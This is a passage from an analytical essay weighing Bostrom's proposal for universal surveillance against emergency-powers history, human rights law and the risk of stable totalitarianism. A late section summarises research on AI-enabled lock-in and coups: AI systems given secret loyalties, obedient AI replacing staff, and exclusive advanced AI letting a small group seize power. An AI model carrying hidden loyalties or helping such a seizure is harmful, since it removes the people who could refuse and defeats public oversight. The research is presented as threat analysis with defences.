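PCLOB warned of "mission creep", the tendency for a government to find new purposes for information it already holds. The phone programme relied on a stretched reading of the law even before anyone misused the data. Congress had written Section 215 of the Patriot Act to let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA used it to collect nearly all call records from certain phone companies every day, on the theory that all the records were relevant because some might turn out to be.

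The rules for searching the records were stricter. Before an analyst could look up a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. But the search could then extend three steps, to that number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone phones a hundred different people, that reaches about a million. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, told Congress that the NSA was also allowed to put the results into a separate database automatically. The board he chaired wanted to require reasonable suspicion for searches of that database too.

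Yet the programme achieved very little. PCLOB found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Two of PCLOB's five members disagreed with the recommendation to shut the programme down. Its record shows that officials can sincerely defend a mass surveillance programme for years without good evidence that it works. It doesn't show that the necklace would fail, since a camera can record someone building a bomb, which wouldn't appear in phone records.

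From 2013, Chicago police scored people on how likely they were to shoot somebody or be shot, partly so that officers and social workers could warn them and offer help. RAND researchers studied the first version and found that people on the list were no more likely to become victims than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers seemed to be using the list to find suspects. The list grew to almost 400,000 people before the city dropped it in 2019. The city's inspector general complained that the scores could count arrests that had never led to a conviction.

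The worst case is Xinjiang, in western China, where the government set up a mass surveillance platform after a series of terrorist attacks. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it told officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

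Bostrom's argument covers only acts that more than 99 per cent or so of the population strongly opposes, so he does not have Xinjiang in mind. But Uyghurs, the main targets of surveillance there, make up less than 1 per cent of China's population, so that limit wouldn't protect their customs if everyone else strongly opposed those customs.

A defender can say, probably correctly, that the Chinese government was already repressive and that a democracy would use the same equipment better. That doesn't help much, because anyone who wants general protection by these means has to want China and North Korea to have the necklace too.

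Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned police from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. It also bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include a foreseeable terrorist attack. But the Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security, and a government would surely describe the necklace as one of those. Britain's government, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from ten to fifty, although Parliament had never passed a law specifically about the technology.

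### Less crime and milder punishment

A fair accounting of these harms would also include the ordinary benefits. Murderers kill about 450,000 people a year worldwide. If the necklace prevented half of those murders, it would save more than two million lives each decade, even if it never caught anyone with a black ball. Bostrom also expects that better policing would reduce the need for harsh penalties. Criminologists have long found that a high chance of getting caught deters people more than a severe sentence does, so a state that caught nearly every thief could deter theft with lighter punishments.

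Existing cameras have had much smaller effects. A 2019 review of 40 years of CCTV research found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. The necklace might do better, because an officer could speak to an attacker or send help, but many killings are committed in anger and take only seconds.

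More targeted systems can also provide some of the benefit. When Denmark began adding most people charged with a serious offence to its DNA database, their reoffending over the next year fell by up to 42 per cent. That supports Bostrom's point about detection but weakens the case for watching people nobody suspects of anything.

Near-perfect enforcement would also apply to bad laws. More than 60 countries still criminalise sex between people of the same sex, and many gay people there live in relative safety only because the police rarely find out. Better detection would make their lives far worse and make it harder for them to organise to change the law. Whether less crime is a benefit depends on what a country counts as a crime, so the necklace would do the most good in countries with decent laws, though these mostly have less violence to prevent.

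### Would it pass the legal tests?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as national security or preventing crime. To judge necessity, courts commonly ask whether the measure would serve its purpose, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the gain is proportionate to the harm.

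These tests don't rule out mass surveillance. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, as long as an independent body authorises the interception and it is supervised throughout. The European Union's highest court was stricter in 2020, ruling that a government may make companies keep everybody's phone and internet records only for a limited time, and only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

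American law works differently, but Medine put a similar policy standard to Congress. He argued that the government should have to show that a power materially improves security, and that if Congress wants a new programme, it should look for the least intrusive alternative.

The necklace would have a clearly legitimate purpose, which is to prevent mass murder. But nobody can show that it would work against a weapon that hasn't been invented, because nobody knows what the cameras would have to recognise. Nor can anyone yet show that narrower measures would fail. A billion deaths would outweigh almost any loss of privacy, but a court would need some idea of how likely they were. A black ball that may not exist is hardly a "present" threat, and it would be hard to call it a "foreseeable" one.

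Defenders can reply that the tests work for dangers that recur. A state can learn from one terrorist attack how to prevent the next, but if the first use of a weapon kills billions, the evidence will come too late for any court to use. This is a real weakness, but if courts stopped asking for evidence, a government could justify any system by imagining a terrible enough weapon. It would be more sensible for courts to accept weaker evidence when the possible disaster is larger, and to make the government return regularly to show what it has learned. Today, that standard could justify close monitoring of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but not filming eight billion people.

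Cameras could interfere with people's privacy even if they stayed off until an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1978 that a law permitting secret surveillance interferes with the privacy of everyone it could apply to, even if they can't prove that officials watched them. A government that hung cameras around people's necks and promised not to use them would probably have to justify them from the first day.

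## Does a threat to humanity suspend ordinary rights?

A government that expected the end of humanity might claim that the usual legal tests no longer applied to it. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern account of when such a claim could be right in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He borrows the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted to violate Norway's neutrality. Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating, but he accepts that a danger can be so grave and so close that a community may override moral rules, even the rule against killing innocent people.

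Walzer argues that a danger must be both grave and close to justify overriding ordinary rights. It must threaten something like the enslavement or massacre of a people, and leaders must have no other reasonable way to prevent it. A defeat that would cost only a province, an indemnity or the leaders' own reputations is not grave enough, though leaders who face defeat often say that their backs are to the wall.

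Walzer's main example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. France had fallen, German armies were winning everywhere, and a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably terrible. Britain's only offensive weapon was its bombers, which were effective only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the attacking planes reached their targets, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Britain could therefore bomb whole cities or hardly bomb Germany at all. Walzer thinks its leaders could justifiably bomb cities, as long as they had looked hard for alternatives and their fear was neither hysterical nor self-serving.

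By July 1942 Churchill said that Russian resistance and American help had opened up other ways to win. The raids continued for almost three more years, and the great majority of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after the emergency had passed. Walzer rejects the later defence that the bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall, because he thinks only the threat of a disastrous defeat can excuse killing innocent people.

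Walzer thinks German civilians kept their rights and that British leaders wronged them by bombing, even when bombing was the right choice. If those rights had been suspended, the civilians would have had nothing to complain about. The leaders had to accept "the burdens of criminality". After the war, Britain gave Arthur Harris, who had run Bomber Command, fewer honours than other commanders, and Walzer thinks a country can reaffirm its rules by disowning people who broke them on its behalf. By the same reasoning, a government that imposed surveillance in an emergency would owe people an admission of wrongdoing and some form of redress.

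### Grave, but how close?

Human extinction is easily grave enough to meet Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency. If a threat to one nation can meet it, so can a threat to all of them. But some of what Bostrom counts as catastrophe would not qualify. His threshold for devastation includes a long economic collapse, which would kill many poor people but is far less grave than the enslavement of nations. A contented world that had given up new technology would also fall far short.

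Closeness is much harder to establish. Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, though Cremer and Kemp point out that the accuracy of this figure is hard to evaluate. Spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 0.18 per cent a year, or one in 550. The total is alarming, but the danger may never look imminent in any single year. A government that treated one in 550 as close enough could declare an emergency now and never have a reason to end it.

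Someone could reply that what matters is how soon the last chance to prevent the disaster will come. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years, and a mission to deflect it had to launch within months, nobody would tell them to wait until the ninth year. This good reply resembles Bostrom's argument for building a surveillance system in advance. But the astronomers would have measured the asteroid's orbit. Nobody has seen a black ball, so we can't tell whether the last chance to stop it will come next year or in 2300.

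Walzer's conditions may also be too strict for surveillance, because he designed them to judge the killing of innocent people. If a great danger could justify burning a city, a smaller one could presumably justify making its inhabitants wear cameras. In a preface published in 2006, he similarly accepts embargoes and weapons inspections against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or mass murder. But he does not think a regime's capacity for massacre is enough to justify war, which counts against the preemptive force that Bostrom defended in 2002. Walzer's reasoning gives some support to close inspection of dangerous laboratories, but much less to watching people at home when nobody has a reason to suspect them.

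Walzer adds another restriction when he discusses Hiroshima. American officials argued that the atomic bomb prevented a far greater slaughter. Walzer answers that the United States was itself threatening that slaughter by insisting on unconditional surrender, and that it owed Japan an attempt at negotiation first. A government can't use a danger as an excuse if it could end the danger by changing its own policy. Cremer and Kemp observe that the people in armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states who create the worst technological hazards often control the surveillance as well. A state that was racing to build a weapon capable of killing everyone would therefore have to try to stop the race before it asked its citizens to give up their rights. Even if it argued that its rivals would carry on, it would still owe them a serious offer of a treaty.

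A state's rivals might also invoke an emergency. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether Walzer's idea of supreme emergency is equally available to our enemies. This is a bigger problem when the threat is to humanity, because any state can claim to be acting for humanity, including both sides of the same dispute.

### Living with a permanent emergency

Walzer believes nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". A country whose enemy has the bomb can defend itself only by threatening to kill millions of people in return. He considers the threat immoral, because it commits a government to mass murder in some circumstances, but thinks it may be necessary for now. So he can't reject surveillance merely because it would be permanent.

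One of Walzer's reasons for tolerating deterrence, however, counts against the surveillance necklace. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer, whereas people who live under the threat of nuclear missiles "lead normal lives". He writes that nobody would have accepted deterrence for long if it had required governments to keep millions of people under restraint. The necklace would restrain everybody, every day. A defender could say that it would not threaten anyone with death, and many people would prefer wearing a camera to having a missile aimed at them. But the necklace would record what they say to their friends, whereas an unused missile does not intrude on their daily lives in this way.

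Walzer also writes that supreme emergency "is never a stable position". He says governments must look for ways out and even take risks to reach them. Disarmament would be a way out of nuclear deterrence. With an easily made weapon, the way out would have to be a reliable defence, since people can't be counted on to forget how to make it. A government that used Walzer's argument would therefore have to work seriously on defences and start removing the cameras before it was certain the defences were perfect.

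### Rights with a breaking point

Deontologists are philosophers who believe in side-constraints, which some longtermists also accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting his organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon should not do it. Many people are less sure when killing one person is the only way to save a billion. Cook (2017) says in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* that perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolute prohibitions is that they allow such catastrophes. Threshold deontologists therefore hold that others may violate a person's right only once the harm at stake reaches a certain level.

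Suppose a threshold deontologist permits torturing an innocent person only when it would prevent more than a million deaths. If extinction were certain, and torture were certain to prevent it, the eight billion lives saved would far exceed that threshold. Any other right with a threshold below the world's population could be overridden in the same way. In practice nobody is ever that certain, so a lot depends on how the theory treats probability. If she multiplies the deaths by the change in risk, she must permit torture whenever it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. If she also counts future lives, as longtermists do, a far smaller cut is enough, and the right gives almost no protection.

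She can avoid this by counting only deaths that are nearly certain unless somebody acts. Remote dangers would then not override the right, and her position would be very similar to Walzer's requirement that the danger be close. But she would also have to forbid torture even when it would remove a one-in-three chance of extinction, which some people will find as hard to accept as an absolute ban.

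The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If a million deaths justify torture and 999,999 do not, then whether the victim may be tortured depends on one more person being in danger. Saul Smilansky thinks a theory with thresholds is not really deontological, though Cook argues that it is. For people living under a government, the threshold's vagueness is more worrying than the theory's classification. A judge can apply a vague standard to evidence in open court, but a ruler who applies it in secret can always find that the danger is large enough.

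Even when a threat is grave enough to justify violating some rights, people may violate only those they must violate to prevent the disaster. Torture would not reveal a bomb-maker whom nobody suspects, and jailing journalists would not stop a virus. If inspecting laboratories were enough to prevent extinction, the threat would not justify cancelling an election.

Deontologists also disagree about what makes surveillance wrong. On one version of the theory, the central wrong is using someone's body, labour or talents without their consent. One test for this is whether the plan would still succeed if that person did not exist. Police who put a camera in an innocent woman's kitchen are not using her in this sense, because they would catch the plotter next door just as easily if she had never lived there. But Bostrom's necklace also records the people around the wearer, so it forces wearers to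 inform on their own families. A deontologist who holds this view might tolerate fixed cameras but still object to the necklace.

### Who decides?

Carl Schmitt, the legal theorist whose ideas reached Thiel, was more interested in who declares an emergency than in what justifies one. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that lawmakers can't describe every emergency in advance, so somebody must decide whether one exists and what to do about it, and the law can't fully bind that person.

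Bostrom's urn fits this argument uncomfortably well, since no legislature can define a black ball before someone draws it. But Schmitt concludes too quickly that because law can't define every danger, it can't control the response. A constitution can specify who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and who may end it, without naming the danger. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months and did not let them appoint themselves.

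Such rules can also fail. The constitution of the Weimar Republic, under which Schmitt was writing, allowed the president to suspend several basic rights to restore public safety. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly, and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The decree remained in force until 1945.

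The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben used this history in *State of Exception* (2003) to argue that exceptions have become a normal way of governing, even in democracies. One of his examples was an American order of November 2001 that allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism. But his theory is not much help in telling a pretext from a real emergency. In February 2020 he published an article on Covid-19 entitled "The invention of an epidemic", and by mid-May the disease had killed more than 30,000 people in Italy.

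### Security for humanity

The Copenhagen School, a group of political scientists including Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, studies a process it calls securitisation. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and if the audience agrees, measures that would normally be unacceptable start to seem legitimate. Hobson and Corry (2023) explain in *Existential security* that Wæver meant this partly as a warning, because he thought scholars who wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues had not considered how the "us-and-them" attitude of security politics would affect those subjects.

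In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) used the theory to support a new kind of policy. He argued that the usual framework of national security could make threats to humanity worse, for example through a nuclear arms race. He proposed "existential security", which would protect humankind from human-made dangers that could destroy civilisation or cause extinction.

Hobson and Corry reply that humanity has no agreed spokesman. They fear that existential security would in practice mean a "global security elite" acting through the existing hierarchy of states, and they point to the violence committed in the name of humanity and civilisation. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A government can withdraw emergency measures when a threat has passed, but if it uses them against risks, it can always find another risk to justify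 keeping them.

These are reasonable worries, but Hobson and Corry give no example of existential risk talk producing such an elite. They also overstate Bostrom's position when they say that his paper advocates extensive exceptional measures. The response to climate change suggests that securitisation is harder than it sounds. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and nobody lost any rights as a result. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution to make climate change a regular part of the UN Security Council's work on conflict. A securitisation theorist could reply that the speakers in these cases failed to persuade their audience. That may be true, but it suggests that the theory explains emergency powers afterwards better than it predicts them.

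### Do emergency powers end?

Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the tendency of governments to use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. They cite research showing that mass panic in disasters, which officials often expect, is a myth, and that elites are the ones who tend to panic. In their best example, the real threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its weapons, and to build up military secrecy on a new scale. They doubt that this made the country safer. A defender of the president's sole power could answer that missiles arriving within about half an hour leave Congress no time to vote, though this doesn't justify the secrecy.

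Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. These are correlations, and badly run countries may have both greater emergency powers and weaker flood defences. The findings still count against the assumption that a government with more power will save more lives.

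Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often emergency powers outlast the emergency, partly because governments usually decide when it is over. In the United States, presidents have declared more than 80 national emergencies under a 1976 law, and roughly half are still in force. The oldest still in force dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, though the hostages came home in January 1981. Most of these emergencies serve as the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, so they show how easily an emergency can persist but provide little evidence about the effect on Americans' liberties.

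Other countries provide clearer warnings that emergency powers can last. Egypt kept one state of emergency in force from 1981 to 2012. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 and ended it within two years, but first it moved several of the new police powers into ordinary law.

Covid-19 is a fairer test, because so many governments took emergency powers at once. Cremer and Kemp report that the use of such powers reached a record in 2020. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice of a radio interview with Kemp, mentions fears that the stricter rules "may quickly become the norm". Most democracies lifted nearly all of them within about three years. In Hungary, a well-known exception, the government replaced its pandemic emergency powers in May 2022 with emergency powers over the war in Ukraine.

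The pandemic supports a moderate version of the stomp reflex, in which some governments abuse their emergency powers and most eventually give them up. But people could see the pandemic receding as vaccines arrived and deaths fell. If a government claimed special powers to prevent extinction, a year without extinction would not show that the danger had passed, and the government would probably say that its powers were working.

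### Derogation without an end date

International law tries to control the use of emergency powers through derogation, in which a state openly suspends some of its obligations under a human rights treaty. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, permits this in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and suspend its obligations only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and it must tell the other parties to the treaty which provisions it has suspended and why.

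Even in an emergency, Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not let states suspend certain rights, including the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, and freedom from torture and slavery. It does let them suspend privacy, free speech and the right to vote. In principle, a state could use Article 4 to make everyone wear a camera, but not to torture a suspected bomber. The treaty's drafters refused to set any threshold at which torture becomes acceptable, although they were writing after a war in which whole nations had faced destruction.

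The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2001 that derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and that a state's main aim must be to restore normal conditions. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar rule, has been more flexible. In a 2009 case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, it said that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It added that its past decisions had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. It still ruled against Britain because the government had detained only foreigners, although some British citizens posed a similar threat.

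Laur (2024) challenges the common belief that the highest courts are the last safeguard against emergency powers in *The Aporia of Adjudicating Emergencies in Liberal Democracies*. The British case partly supports both sides. Judges found the detentions unlawful, but some of the men had been locked up for three years by the time Britain's own highest court ruled in their favour.

Article 4 could work reasonably well in the first weeks after somebody drew a black ball, but it is badly suited to a danger with no end date. A government can't aim to restore normal conditions if the instructions for making the weapon will always be available, and a state that derogated permanently would in effect be rewriting the treaty on its own. Notifying other governments would also be a weak check if all of them had suspended the same rights. Article 4 gives a state no authority over other countries, so it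 could not justify forcing surveillance on one of Bostrom's "delinquent" states.

Permanent surveillance would therefore have to rest on ordinary law and meet the proportionality tests that courts already apply to surveillance. Legislators could borrow some safeguards from emergency law. Shea notes in *Living in a perpetual state of emergency* that most democratic constitutions require emergency measures to be proportionate, limited in time and subject to review by parliament. A time limit alone achieves little if ministers can renew the measures when it expires. The Justice Gap, a British law magazine, warns that a cynical government could reissue emergency regulations every seven days, even after Parliament had voted them down.

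South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew after the first extension, which needs a majority in the National Assembly. Each later extension needs 60 per cent and lasts at most three months. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the requirement in steps to 80 per cent. This would work well against a government that was exaggerating the danger, but if the danger were real, just over a fifth of the legislators could shut down a surveillance system on which billions of lives depended. Legislators might also be too frightened to vote against the system, since its cameras would have recorded every conversation about how to vote.

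## Could the remedy produce a permanent totalitarian state?

If legislators were too frightened to vote against the cameras, the public would have to find another way to remove the cameras, which would record every attempt to organise. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove any longer, from within or from outside. Many people who worry about black balls also worry about stable totalitarianism, and they have produced some of the most careful writing on it.

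### A catastrophe with survivors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. He means a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form it can't escape. People might hate such a world but be unable to coordinate a change. They might want it, because nearly everyone has accepted a disastrous ideology. Or a small group might force it on everyone else. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, concentrates on this last case. The surveillance necklace would help a small group stay in power. It could also keep a disastrous ideology going by exposing the first few people who doubted it.

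For Ord, a tyranny can be an existential catastrophe without lasting for ever. He asks what humanity's prospects would be once it ended. If a regime ruled for 500 years and then left people as able as before to build a good future, it would be a dark age but not an existential catastrophe. It would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted until something else wiped out humanity.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill raises a broader worry, that one set of values could come to control the world for an extremely long time. He calls this value lock-in. It could happen even under rulers who are kind and popular. A well-meaning world government founded in 1700 might have made slavery permanent, and people today presumably have moral blind spots too. MacAskill admits a paradox, because the world may have to lock in a few rules, such as protection for free debate, to stop anyone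 from locking in everything else.

### How totalitarian governments ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian regimes had fallen to find out whether they were short-lived by nature or by luck. If they were short-lived by nature, a lasting one would hardly be worth worrying about. He thinks it was mostly luck, though he admits that there are very few cases and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one.

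Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and only military defeat ended it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan thinks Hitler would have remained dictator for life if he had been more cautious.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and denounced Stalin, which demoralised the party faithful. The leaders who removed him ended public discussion of the party's crimes but didn't bring back mass murder. Reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find as they aged, and in 1985 the leadership passed to the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and turned a totalitarian state into an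 authoritarian one.

Caplan argues that the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. People often say the systems collapsed because they didn't work, but he points out that they were most secure when they worked worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

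Caplan attributes the change of heart to the existence of free countries nearby. Senior officials, including future leaders, travelled abroad, saw that foreigners were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can avoid this by isolating itself, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

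North Korea has been more durable than this account would predict. It has passed power from father to son twice, the second time in 2011, after Caplan wrote, and it has now lasted longer than Soviet communism did. It is desperately poor, but it has nuclear weapons, so trying to overthrow it would be risky. Hereditary succession and nuclear weapons seem to have solved much of the problem of keeping the regime in power, without any new technology.

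### Closing the exits

Caplan doesn't think surveillance would make a totalitarian regime last longer. Secret police already kept the public quiet, and after Stalin the Soviet Union did this by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who kept their doubts to themselves, which cameras can't detect. He worries more about brain scans that could detect disloyal officials, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening for independent minds, and medicine that would let a dictator live indefinitely. He writes that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had had that medicine.

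Caplan is right about the telescreens in Orwell's *1984*, but the necklace would be much more useful to a dictator. Doubters usually confide in somebody. Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that, on the night before he became leader, he told his wife that the country couldn't go on living like this. They talked in the garden because they never discussed serious matters indoors, where someone might be listening. A necklace would have recorded the conversation, and software could have flagged it before the party's leaders met the next day. Recording officials all the time and analyzing the recordings with software would therefore make it much harder for a secret doubter to reach power, which Caplan thought surveillance could not prevent.

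Caplan fears world government more than any other political development. Officials would have no free countries to visit and compare with their own, and the regime could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's novel, would be nearly as stable. If a world government does form, Caplan expects it to happen gradually and peacefully, perhaps through the merger of regional unions like the European Union or the growing powers of an environmental agency. He also thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world, an idea that Thiel has since turned into a theory about the Antichrist.

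Caplan put numbers on all this. They are for a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts for a thousand years or more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
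| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He calls the estimates guesswork, and gives them mainly so that people can see his view and dispute it. On his blog, Econlib (2008), he added that such an order was "probably more likely than most people think". The last two rows matter most for this debate, since they differ by a factor of 250. Together with his overall figure of 5 per cent, they also imply that he sees at most a one-in-five chance of a world government, unless he gives the cases in between less than 0.1 per cent.

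These figures don't directly measure what a world government would cause, because a tyrant could also reduce the number of countries to one by conquering the rest. But Caplan thinks any world government would begin democratically, so he must expect most of the danger to come from later decay. The Cato Institute also warns that an elected world government could degenerate this way.

Bostrom disagreed with Caplan in private correspondence, which Caplan reports in a footnote. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. He had also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do so.

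*Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview of the problem, is also fairly reassuring. It ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which involves several unlikely steps. But a country that already made everyone wear a surveillance necklace would have completed one of those steps before a tyrant took power.

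### Rule without followers

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out in detail what advanced AI could do for a dictator, which nobody had done when Caplan wrote. The article is on the site of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. The three writers assume somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental work at least as well as a person, and ask how long an institution run by such systems could keep pursuing the same goals.

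Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. Digital records can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and corrects errors as they appear. An institution's founders could store a detailed account of what they wanted, or an AI that understood it, and consult the original whenever a dispute arose. Several copies of the AI could check one another's decisions, and the institution could reset any copy whose values had begun to shift. If the institution also faced no military or economic rival, the three authors think it could probably keep to its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

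AI might not store its values as neatly as a computer stores a file. Human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions that change with experience, and AI values could turn out to be similar. But an institution that compares its current systems with old copies doesn't need their values to stay fixed if it can reliably detect changes. A more serious limit is that the argument is mostly about what a dominant institution could do, with little about how likely any institution is to become dominant.

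*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help a person or small group seize power. A person who wants to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over from Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties,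 and avoid giving one group exclusive access.

Their third route resembles the possibility Caplan dismissed. He assumed that a breakthrough would leak or that rivals would copy it, but a lead of months might be enough for a group that needed only to take over its own government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that could arise without a coup. Governments treat their citizens tolerably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, a government could ignore its people and lose much less by doing so.

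Bostrom's necklace still depends on human officers, and an officer told to look for trade unionists could refuse the order or leak it. Replacing the officers with AI would be cheaper and probably more accurate, but it would remove the last people who could refuse. Much of the danger from AI would exist without the necklaces, though, so a critic can blame the surveillance only for the danger it adds.

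### Weighing one disaster against the other

Suppose a government wants to compare the risks over the next hundred years. Let $p$ be the chance of devastation without the surveillance system, $r$ the share of that risk the system removes, $q$ the amount by which the system increases the chance of permanent tyranny, and $d$ how bad permanent tyranny is compared with devastation. If devastation counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm without the system is $p$, and with it $p(1-r) + qd$. The system reduces the expected harm only if

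$$p \times r > q \times d.$$

As an invented example, let $p$ be 5 per cent, $r$ 0.6 and $q$ 2 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent of a devastation. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, the expected harm is 2 per cent and the system is worth having. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the expected harm is 20 per cent, nearly seven times the benefit. The harm equals the benefit when $d$ is 1.5, so two people who agreed about every probability could still reach opposite conclusions because one of them thought tyranny slightly worse than the other did.

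The formula leaves out the harm that surveillance does even when nobody abuses it, and the ordinary murders it would prevent. It can't settle the question, since nobody knows $p$ or has measured $q$. But it does show that a defender of the system can't rely on a high $p$ alone if the system would work badly or if the tyranny it might lead to would be much worse than the disaster.

Caplan's guesses imply that a world government would raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny from 0.1 to 25 per cent. If that is right, and the government removed 60 per cent of the risk of devastation, it would be worthwhile only if that risk was above 41.5 per cent over the same period, even with $d$ at 1. Someone fairly confident that the world is vulnerable could accept that. With $d$ at 10, no probability of devastation would be high enough.

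The value of $d$ depends on the kind of disaster the black ball would cause. A disaster whose death toll only just met Bostrom's threshold would leave nearly seven billion people to rebuild, whereas permanent tyranny would leave no chance of recovery. Someone who cared only about the long-run future and thought one devastation in twenty would lead to permanent ruin would have to regard tyranny as about twenty times as bad as a devastation. The system in the example would then be worth having only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 0.15 percentage points. In this case, longtermism gives a strong reason to oppose the surveillance that critics accuse it of licensing.

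People who care only about those now alive can reach a similar result, though less easily. If devastation kills 15 per cent of people and tyranny makes everyone's remaining life worse by some fraction, then $d$ is that fraction divided by 0.15. It passes 1.5 once tyranny takes away 22.5 per cent of the value of an ordinary life, and most people would probably say that living under Stalin took away more. (Counting what the survivors of a devastation would suffer raises the figure somewhat.)

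The longtermist case against surveillance is much weaker when the black ball would kill everybody. Extinction is permanent, so $d$ falls to about 1. It could be lower still, since even the worst tyranny might end one day. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but few people would choose extinction for everyone for that reason. He also concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. But he doubts most claims of that kind, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people at the time believed.

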